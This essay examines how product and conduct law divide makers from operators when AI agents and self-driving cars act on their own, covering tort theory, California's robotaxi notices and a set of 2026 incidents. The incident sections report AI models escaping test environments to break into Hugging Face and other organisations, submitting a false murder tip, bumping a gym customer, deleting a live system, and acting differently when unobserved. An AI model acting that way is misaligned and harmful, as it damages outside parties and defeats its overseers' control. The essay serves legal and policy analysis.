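# Who regulates conduct when an AI product is also the operator

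## How does the law divide a product's maker from its operator?

Safety law usually has two parts. Product rules cover a product's design, testing, documentation and sale, and bind its maker. Conduct rules, such as the requirement to stop at a red light, cover how people carry out an activity, and bind the operator, meaning whoever carries out or directs it. For most products, nobody has to think about the boundary between the two, because a car or a scalpel does nothing until a person uses it.

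Artificial intelligence (AI) has blurred the division between a product's maker and its operator. A self-driving car is a product that also drives. An AI agent, which is software that works towards a goal with little human approval, is a product that may buy, advise or file documents. Legislators wrote most conduct rules with a human operator in mind, so it is often unclear whom those rules bind when the product is also the operator.

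### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

Car regulation in the United States shows the division clearly. A federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets safety standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet these standards before selling them, and the agency investigates defects and manages recalls afterwards. The states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a guide for state legislatures, lists both sets of responsibilities and leaves to the states "the human driver and most other aspects of motor vehicle operation". Congress can influence drivers only indirectly, mostly by granting or withholding money, according to its research arm, the Congressional Research Service (2020).

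A police officer who stops a speeding car fines the driver, not the manufacturer. When a batch of cars has bad brakes, NHTSA deals with the manufacturer, and no driver loses a licence. The rules for drivers and manufacturers also depend on each other. One federal vehicle standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which assumes a human driver. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, gave this example in comments to the White House on rules that assume a human operator.

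Aviation law makes the same division between product and operator. The Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs and separately certifies pilots, who must also hold a medical certificate. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration approves the riskiest devices before sale, while state boards license the doctors who use them.

### Rules before the harm, payment after it

Makers and operators are both subject to regulation and liability. Regulation determines who may act, what rules they must follow and what penalties they face for breaking them, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability determines who pays once harm has happened. For example, a driver who runs a red light owes a fine even if the junction is empty, and may also owe damages if they hit a cyclist.

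Most liability for accidents falls under tort law, the body of rules on remedies for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives it at least three purposes: compensating the injured, deterring risky behaviour and punishing wrongdoers. Four concepts largely determine how tort law separates a product's maker from its operator.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, as when a motorist looks at a phone and hits another car. The injured person must usually prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the injury is a kind that courts recognise, and that the breach caused it in a reasonably direct and foreseeable way. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, which matters for software that handles money but has no physical contact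 with people.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so a firm whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall pays for the damage however careful it was. Courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, and negligence remains the dominant form of liability, as Shavell noted in his economic survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005).

Product liability is also strict, but it applies only if the injured person shows a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. A car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake hose is defective, but if a drunk driver crashes a sound car, the maker owes nothing.

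Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong. If an employee on company business carelessly crashes the company car, the employer may have to pay. The employer usually owes nothing for what the employee does outside the job.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that determine whether liability alone, through the threat of damages, makes people careful enough: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A driver with few assets can easily cause an accident they can't pay for, but traffic law gives them a reason to slow down regardless of their wealth. Regulation also has weaknesses, chiefly that regulators know too little about particular risks. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially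 Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

### Why it made sense to divide them

The maker of a car controls its design, including the brakes, and the driver controls how it is driven, including when to brake for a child about to step off the kerb. Each can reduce the risk in ways that the other cannot, so it helps to give each a separate reason to do so.

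There is a more exact version of this argument in Shavell's analysis of accidents that two parties cause together. His examples are two drivers who race each other and two firms that operate a refinery, but a maker and a driver fit the same model. Suppose the maker spends x₁ on safer design and the driver spends x₂ on care at the wheel. An accident happens with probability p(x₁, x₂), which falls as either of them spends more, and it causes harm h. The best result for society is the one that minimises the total cost:

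x₁ + x₂ + p(x₁, x₂)h

Suppose a court always splits the damages equally between maker and driver, however careful each was. If a better brake sensor costs the maker $60 per car and prevents $100 of expected harm, fitting it saves the maker only $50 in damages, so the maker leaves it out. The driver has the same reason to be less attentive.

Suppose instead that each party has its own standard of care and pays only for falling short of it. If the driver has been careful, a careless maker faces the full $100, so the sensor is worth fitting. Likewise, a careless driver faces the full loss if the maker has been careful. Shavell shows that if the courts set both standards correctly, the only stable outcome is that both parties take proper care.

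That result depends on courts knowing what proper care would be for each party, and they cannot observe some kinds of care at all, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A negligence standard also gives people no reason to drive less, since a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes. Actual product liability is strict in form, so it matches the model only loosely. I would not read the algebra as a description of the courts, but it does explain why looking for a single culprit is often a mistake. Shavell points out that the older idea of the "least-cost avoider", the party who could prevent an accident at the lowest cost, assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, which is seldom true on the road.

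The division was never complete. Employers are liable for their employees' driving at work even though they aren't behind the wheel, and Shavell gives two main reasons. The employer often knows more about the danger and can reduce it, for instance by requiring a training course or buying a safer tanker truck. The employer also usually has more money, so the threat of damages can deter it.

### What an AI agent is

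An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on outside systems, such as websites, databases or payment services, with little human approval. The term has no settled legal meaning, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the omission as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems rather than particular ways of building them.

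Researchers have had to decide for themselves what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents that met four criteria. Each had to work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level goal, be able to change things on a computer as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. In practice, pursuing a high-level goal meant making at least three tool calls (uses of outside software) without step-by-step instructions.

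Agents are awkward for the law because they can change things themselves. A chatbot can write malicious code, but a person still has to run it before it does any damage, whereas an agent can break into a website directly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that much AI regulation assumes an AI system is a fixed object that affects the world only through its human users, and that agents undo this assumption.

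A vending machine illustrates how an AI product can also be the operator. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run one in its office, which meant choosing stock, setting prices and managing inventory. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Later models did the job much better in the same office, but competence doesn't matter here, because no employee had set the price of a cube, whether it was a good price or a bad one.

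Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Staufer and colleagues use a scale on which the user may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Some chat assistants carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt, while some browser agents complete a whole task with little chance for the user to step in. The same product's place on the scale can also change with the task.

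### Two ways for product and operator to merge

Saying that an AI product "is also the operator" can mean that the machine carries out the activity, even though somebody else owns or directs it. It can also mean that one company both makes and runs the machine. Either can be true without the other. A bus manufacturer that ran its own bus line with human drivers would be both maker and operator, but the police could still fine the driver. A family can own a self-driving car that it had no part in building.

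*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of staff. One agent searches patent databases for ideas, and another builds a software demo. If the demo infringes a patent, the conduct is the same as if an employee had built it. But the agent is not a legal person, and it is hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for what it did.

The care that a driver used to take (x₂ in the model above) is now built into the product, and the owner has little left to be careful about. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that on roads where cars drive themselves, travellers are no longer drivers, so liability for driver fault stops reducing accidents.

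Liability is simpler when one company both makes and runs its machines, because it controls the care taken in each. A court that holds the company liable for the whole harm gives it a reason to spend the right amount on both, and doesn't have to split damages between maker and operator. This does not settle who needs a licence or who is fined when nobody was hurt.

Most situations fall into one of four cases. A machine carries out the activity in all of them, but they differ in who is responsible for it.

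| Case | Who makes the machine | Who instructs it | Who runs it from day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleet | The fleet company, at least the driving system | The passenger, who picks the destination | The fleet company |
| Privately owned self-driving car | A carmaker or software company | The owner | The owner |
| Consumer's shopping agent on its developer's servers | The developer | The consumer | The developer |
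| Company's recruitment agent on another firm's model | A model developer, often with a separate software vendor | The employer | The employer, often on the vendor's platform |

Robotaxis are no longer a marginal case. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo shares the role of maker with other companies. It buys vans from the carmaker Zeekr and fits them with computers and sensors (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo makes the part that drives, which is the part that matters for traffic law, but another company might be at fault for a failed door latch.

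The owner of a private self-driving car keeps some of an operator's powers, such as deciding when to use the car and whether to replace worn tyres, but does not decide whether it stops at a red light.

With the shopping agent, the two parts of "carries out or directs" apply to different parties: the consumer directs the purchase and OpenAI's system carries it out. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, as Staufer and colleagues documented it at the end of 2025, works in a virtual browser on a computer that OpenAI hosts, and OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it. The consumer must approve sensitive steps such as checkout, which briefly keeps a human in the operator's role, but this safeguard may not always work. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from an American AI policy group, cites a case in which an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, reportedly spent a user's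 money without authorisation.

The recruitment agent involves the most companies. Of the 30 agents in the index, 11 are marketed for automating business functions such as human resources and sales, and nearly all 30 rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The index's closest detailed example is from HubSpot, a business software company whose customers create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer decides what the agent is for. Once the customer has switched the agent on, a change in a database can trigger it without anyone's approval. The EU AI Act would sort these companies into providers, who put a system on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of the platform and its customer. The platform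 cannot foresee every use customers will make of it, and customers have no way to inspect the underlying model's behavior.

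## What is missing when the AI does the operating?

Conduct rules serve several purposes, and traffic law serves all of them. It identifies the driver as the person who must obey. It requires a driving test to keep unqualified drivers off the road. It often takes account of state of mind, so aiming a car at someone is a worse offence than skidding into them. Fines, courses and suspended licences punish bad drivers and are meant to correct them. All of this depends on the driver being human. In 2026 several AI agents did things that could have led to a human's arrest, and officials had to look for laws that applied.

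### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent, which had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no open internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on other services. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account and treated the incident as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous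 actions that no human directed".

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, saying it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control. Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. Such laws fit the case awkwardly because they mainly protect consumers from dishonest businesses, and Hugging Face's complaint was about a break-in.

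OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. An outside firm had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious of the first three cases, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate, so METR's access rests on a contract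 rather than legal power.

In another case, the operator was in effect a public authority, not the company that built the model. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on the incident and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

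Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Some incidents were much less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form or worked around a restriction on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

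One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports. It had none. A spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Police officials met Anthropic's representatives, as *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) describes. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune (October 2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*

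In the last case, an ordinary customer asked his AI agent to find him a place in a full gym class in Australia. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the incident but does not name the agent's maker.

The better-documented cases compare as follows.

| Incident | Who built the model | Who ran it | Who was affected | Official response and its basis |
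|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face and four accounts elsewhere | Letter from 15 states; Alabama subpoena under consumer-protection law |
| Four intrusions in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, with an outside testing firm | Several organisations | None reported; METR's review is contractual |
| UK government test | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | People and organisations outside the test | The institute reported on itself and changed its practice |
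| False murder tip | Anthropic | Anthropic | Philadelphia police | Meeting with the company; no legal power reported |
| Gym booking | Not named | A private user | The gym and another customer | None reported |

### Who must obey, and who checks that they can

An AI agent cannot be fined because it is not a legal person, so a conduct rule has to bind a human or a company instead. Identifying who is responsible is simple enough when one company fills every role, as OpenAI did in July, but harder with an agent like the one that booked the gym class. Axios lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user as parties that might share responsibility. The European think tank interface calls this the "many hands" problem.

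Agents can also pass work to one another. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at a Harvard research centre, on a task that one agent splits among thousands of others. By the time they finish, no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

Checking an agent's competence in advance is also difficult. A driving test works because people drive in much the same way after they pass it, but an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the software around it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An examiner would therefore have to test the model, software and instructions together, and retest them whenever any of them changed.

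Tests can also miss serious misconduct. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It later built a simulation of one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate may be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet. A driving test doesn't have this problem because learners know that the road is real, although they may still behave better in front of an examiner.

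The intrusions happened during tests of what the models could do, and they affected people who were not part of the tests. Testing is still worthwhile, but the body that runs the tests also needs rules.

This gap matters mainly for activities that require a licence, such as giving medical treatment or driving a car, because an agent can do them without passing the exam a person would have to pass. It matters less for tasks like booking a gym class, which nobody needs a licence to do.

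### Judging a state of mind

State of mind often separates a crime from an accident. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", so somebody who opens the wrong account by mistake has not committed that crime. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts told Bloomberg intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone.

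A prosecutor would first look for a human who had the necessary intent. OpenAI's staff did tell the models to hack, but only inside a closed test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Malice and intent are different, but nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee wanted the models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

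Knowledge was also spread across OpenAI's staff. One team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand how significant that was. This might amount to carelessness about whether a model will get out, but that is different from intending a break-in. The hacking law covers some reckless damage, but that offence also requires intentional access.

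The other possibility is to look for intent in the agent. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and one of the OpenAI agents wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about the attack on Hugging Face. If a human hacker had written that sentence, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of intent.

Such sentences are weaker evidence about a model. In July Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that claim and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit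 possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic now calls the behaviour reckless, meaning a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. But criminal law usually uses the word for a person who knew of a serious risk and ignored it, and Anthropic's experiments do not settle whether Claude knew anything in that sense. Even if they did, a court would still need a rule attributing the model's state of mind to a company.

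Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law," as Stanciuc reports. The false murder tip comes close to an example. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence for someone to pretend to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none. A person who sent the same message would have committed that offence even if a spam filter caught it. But nobody at Anthropic pretended to know anything about the murder, and the model can't be a defendant.

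Weil's statement is most convincing where the company was careful too, because then there is neither a crime nor negligence. It is less convincing about Hugging Face, because OpenAI has said that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and that is the kind of fact used to support a negligence claim. Negligence depends on how careful the company was, so nobody has to establish what the model intended. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the data inside.

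Negligence has its own difficulties, though. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. Injured people would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Weil (2026) proposes changes to the law for this reason in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, and bills in Congress would make developers liable more often.

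### Punishing and correcting

Fines deter drivers because drivers don't want to lose money. An AI agent usually has no money of its own and no career to lose, so a penalty has to fall on a person or company that can change what the agent does.

Companies can correct a model very effectively. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. This is like taking away a driver's licence, except that a company can withdraw every copy of a model at once. It can also retrain a model and replace the old version everywhere, much faster than any state could retrain all its drivers.

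But OpenAI decided on these measures itself. The attorneys general had asked it to stop certain tests and threatened legal action, but their letter was not a court order.

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force made a broader demand. It told AI firms to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stanciuc reports. It is unclear what the group could do to a firm that ignored the demand.

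The administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But organisations can't easily sue over an intrusion they haven't noticed, and two of those that Claude entered did not know about it until Anthropic told them. A reporting duty would help, but only if companies look for incidents. Anthropic missed its fourth case in a search of about 141,000 test records and found it only after looking at more.

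### Why product rules do not fill in

Many product rules apply when a company puts something on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring a safety certificate before sale would not have applied to it.

When a company does sell an agent, the agent's design reveals only part of what it will do. The rest depends on the instructions, tools and permissions that people give it later. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Kiro could not have caused that outage if it had worked only on a test copy. Testing before sale therefore reveals less about an agent than about a car's brakes, where the results remain informative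 whoever owns the car. For example, testing an agent without a credit card reveals little about how it will spend money once it has one.

Gardhouse and Oueslati find that several of the EU AI Act's requirements fit agents poorly. The Act requires some systems to be accurate, which makes sense if their answers are right or wrong. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct result. The Act's rules on data are written for a fixed dataset that the provider can check before release, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works. The Act also requires a way to stop the system, which is little use once an agent has made an irreversible payment.

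Product rules can still apply after a sale. A car regulator can order a recall years later, and an AI regulator could have similar powers. But recalls deal with faults in a product, and it isn't always clear that a harmful act reveals one. The Australian agent was presumably meant to do things like book classes, and it did get its user a place. A traffic officer can stop a driver who runs a red light without proving that the car is defective, but under product rules, an authority that objects to one bad booking may have to show that something is wrong with the whole design.

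### The company behind the system

Some lawyers think the gap is exaggerated, because there is always a company behind the system. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the paper argues that tort law needs targeted refinements, and that the problems peculiar to AI arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper, which also argues that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

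California has written part of this idea into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, no one who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026).

The 2026 incidents give this view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward, and Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. But knowing which company is behind an agent does not settle whether that company had a duty to prevent what happened. If a tree blows down in a storm and crushes a neighbour's car, everyone knows who owns the tree, but the owner usually pays only if they failed to look after it. AB 316 removes one defence, but the injured person must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still saw gaps in December,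 especially for the developers of AI models.

The objection is also mainly about who pays for harm, so it is much stronger on liability than on regulation. The false tip did little or no measurable damage, so the Philadelphia police would have little to sue over. But they still have good reason to want a rule against false tips that applies before a tip sends detectives after an innocent person.

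There may not always be a company behind the AI, either. Farrar describes a proposal by Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals. Dangerous dogs had owners who answered for them, while wolves had none. The AI equivalent of a wolf would be a network of agents that earns its own money and creates new agents, with no person or company in control. Farrar presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of this, but it seems closer to a dangerous dog that escaped its owner, since OpenAI built the models, ran them and shut the main one down.

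The law remained unclear even after the owner was known. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. More than a month later, Alabama was still trying to find out whether the company had broken state law.

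## Who answers to traffic law when a car drives itself in the United States?

Road law has had longer than most fields to prepare for machines that operate themselves, because companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads years before AI agents could make bookings. In September 2025, however, California law still let officers ticket only drivers or operators for moving violations, which are offences committed in traffic. That month, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The police said that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*. They had to contact the company instead, as Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* reports.

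### When driving becomes vehicle performance

In the United States, NHTSA usually regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. Stopping at a red light used to depend on the driver, so the states regulated it. In a self-driving car, it depends on cameras, computers and software, which are parts of the vehicle, so it falls under NHTSA as well.

State and federal governments can therefore both claim authority over the same driving behavior. Ordinary state traffic law requires drivers to give way to ambulances, but on 8 July 2026 the administrator of the federal regulator NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of self-driving cars about "a disturbing trend" of their vehicles interfering with police, ambulances and fire trucks. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the letter's obvious target.

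A small offence might draw no action from either the federal government or the state. No federal standard covers where a car may make a U-turn. NHTSA can order a recall over a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, but one U-turn that hurt nobody is weak evidence of such a defect. State law applies to a single offence, but in San Bruno there was no driver to ticket.

Nearly ten years earlier, NHTSA had faced the question of who the driver is. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, was designing a car without a steering wheel or pedals and asked the agency how the federal vehicle standards would apply, since many of them mention a driver. In a letter of 4 February 2016, NHTSA's chief counsel accepted that the driver of such a car was the self-driving system, not any of the passengers. If no occupant could drive, he reasoned, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to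 whoever) is doing the driving".

This solved only part of Google's problem. If a standard required a warning light to be visible to the driver, Google could now argue that the information only had to reach the system, but NHTSA had no test to check that it did. The brake standard required a foot control, which the system could not use, so Google would have needed an exemption or a new rule. The letter also dealt only with federal vehicle standards. The states were responsible for deciding whether the system could have a driving licence and who would get the ticket if the car ran a red light.

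### Whom state laws call the operator

Many states have since defined the operator of a self-driving car, but in different ways. In Florida, "the automated driving system, when engaged, shall be deemed to be the operator". This makes driverless cars lawful under rules that assume every vehicle has an operator, but police still have nobody to fine when one breaks a traffic law.

Texas legislators avoided that difficulty in 2017 by making a person or company the operator. Under their law, "the owner of the automated driving system is considered the operator" for the purpose of assessing whether the car obeyed traffic law. Georgia's definition of an operator covers anyone who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" with the system switched on.

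The Texas definition works well for a robotaxi fleet, where one company owns the cars and the software. It is less clear for a family's self-driving car, because the family owns the car but may only license the software from the carmaker. Georgia's definition could cover a parent who sends the car to collect a child from school. If the aim is to put the duty on whoever can improve the driving, the parent is the wrong choice, because they have no say in whether the car stops at a red light.

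Since 2012, California law has defined the operator of a self-driving car with nobody in the driver's seat as the person who causes the technology to engage. A lawyer could argue that this already covered Waymo in San Bruno, since a company is legally a person, but the police still couldn't write a ticket. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained to the Los Angeles Times that ordinary citations "must be issued to a licensed person" and count against that person's driving licence (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). So naming an operator in a statute isn't enough if the rest of the ticketing system is designed for humans with licences.

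The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, proposed a more complete answer in 2019. Its Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act creates a role called the automated driving provider. A company volunteers for the role by declaring itself to the state and listing the vehicles it will answer for. It must show some connection to the technology, such as having helped substantially to develop the system. It is then the legal driver of those vehicles whenever they drive themselves. The provider could be a software developer, a carmaker, a fleet company or an insurer.

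The model act enforces this through vehicle registration. An owner can register an automated vehicle only if a company has agreed to answer for it as its provider. British law has a similar role, the authorised self-driving entity.

### How California's notices work

California instead kept its definition of the operator and gave police a new kind of notice to send to the manufacturer. Phil Ting, the state legislator who wrote the law, AB 1777, said it "would treat driverless cars as if there was a real person behind the wheel", according to Piedmont Exedra. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the DMV had to write detailed rules before police could use the notices. The state approved those rules on 28 April 2026, and police could issue notices from 1 July.

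The scheme depends on a permit that the manufacturer must already hold. "Manufacturer" includes a company that adds self-driving technology to a finished vehicle, so the manufacturer of a Waymo robotaxi is Waymo, not the carmaker that built the van. Before carrying the public in ordinary cars, the company must complete 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

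The permit is the closest thing California has to a driving test for a self-driving car. It has no expiry date, but the company needs new approval to use a new type of road, expand to a new area, add a vehicle model or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, lists seven such changes. Updating the driving software is not one of them, even though an update can change how every car in the fleet drives.

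When a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A police officer sees the offence and fills in a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The officer records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself.
2. If the officer has stopped the car, the notice goes where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, or to a company employee who comes to the scene. Otherwise, the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV.
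3. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous, the manufacturer has 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and can demand more information, including video, sensor data and the steering and braking commands that the system gave.
5. If the company can't fix the problem, or the offences continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

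California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns manufacturers that a company can also lose its permit if it doesn't pass on a notice. The threat matters because the rules leave it to the company to report the offence to its own regulator after a traffic stop.

A notice is only an allegation. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute it. The statute also sets no fine, and Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, found no specific financial or criminal penalty for the companies. The DMV describes the notices as a way for police to "cite" companies, but most drivers would expect a citation to carry a fine.

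Suppose a human driver and a robotaxi each run the same red light in Los Angeles. An officer sees both, and nobody is hurt.

| | Human driver | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the document | The driver | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
| Cost of one offence | Roughly $500, including surcharges | Nothing |
| Effect on the record | Usually one point on the driver's licence | A notice in the DMV's files |
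| Who decides a dispute | A traffic court | The DMV, with a hearing if it acts against the permit |
| Repeat offences | Four points in a year can lead to suspension | The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit, with no fixed threshold |
| Who might drive better afterwards | One driver | Every car that runs the corrected software |

The DMV's rules list running a red light as an example of unsafe driving that may justify giving the company a shorter deadline to supply information. Beyond that, the outcome depends on the DMV's judgement.

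There are good reasons not to copy the points system. A driver who gets four tickets in a year is probably a bad driver, but a company with 4,000 cars will collect four tickets quickly even if its cars drive much better than people do, because they cover so many miles. A rate per mile would be fairer. The DMV could calculate one from the mileage that manufacturers must report every quarter, but the rules do not require it to.

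The absence of a fine may also matter less than it seems. San Francisco can already fine Waymo for parking violations, because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner and doesn't require a driver. Waymo received 589 parking tickets there in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million, or about $120 each. These figures suggest that a company can treat small fines as a business expense, though they don't show whether Waymo's cars got worse at parking, because its service also grew.

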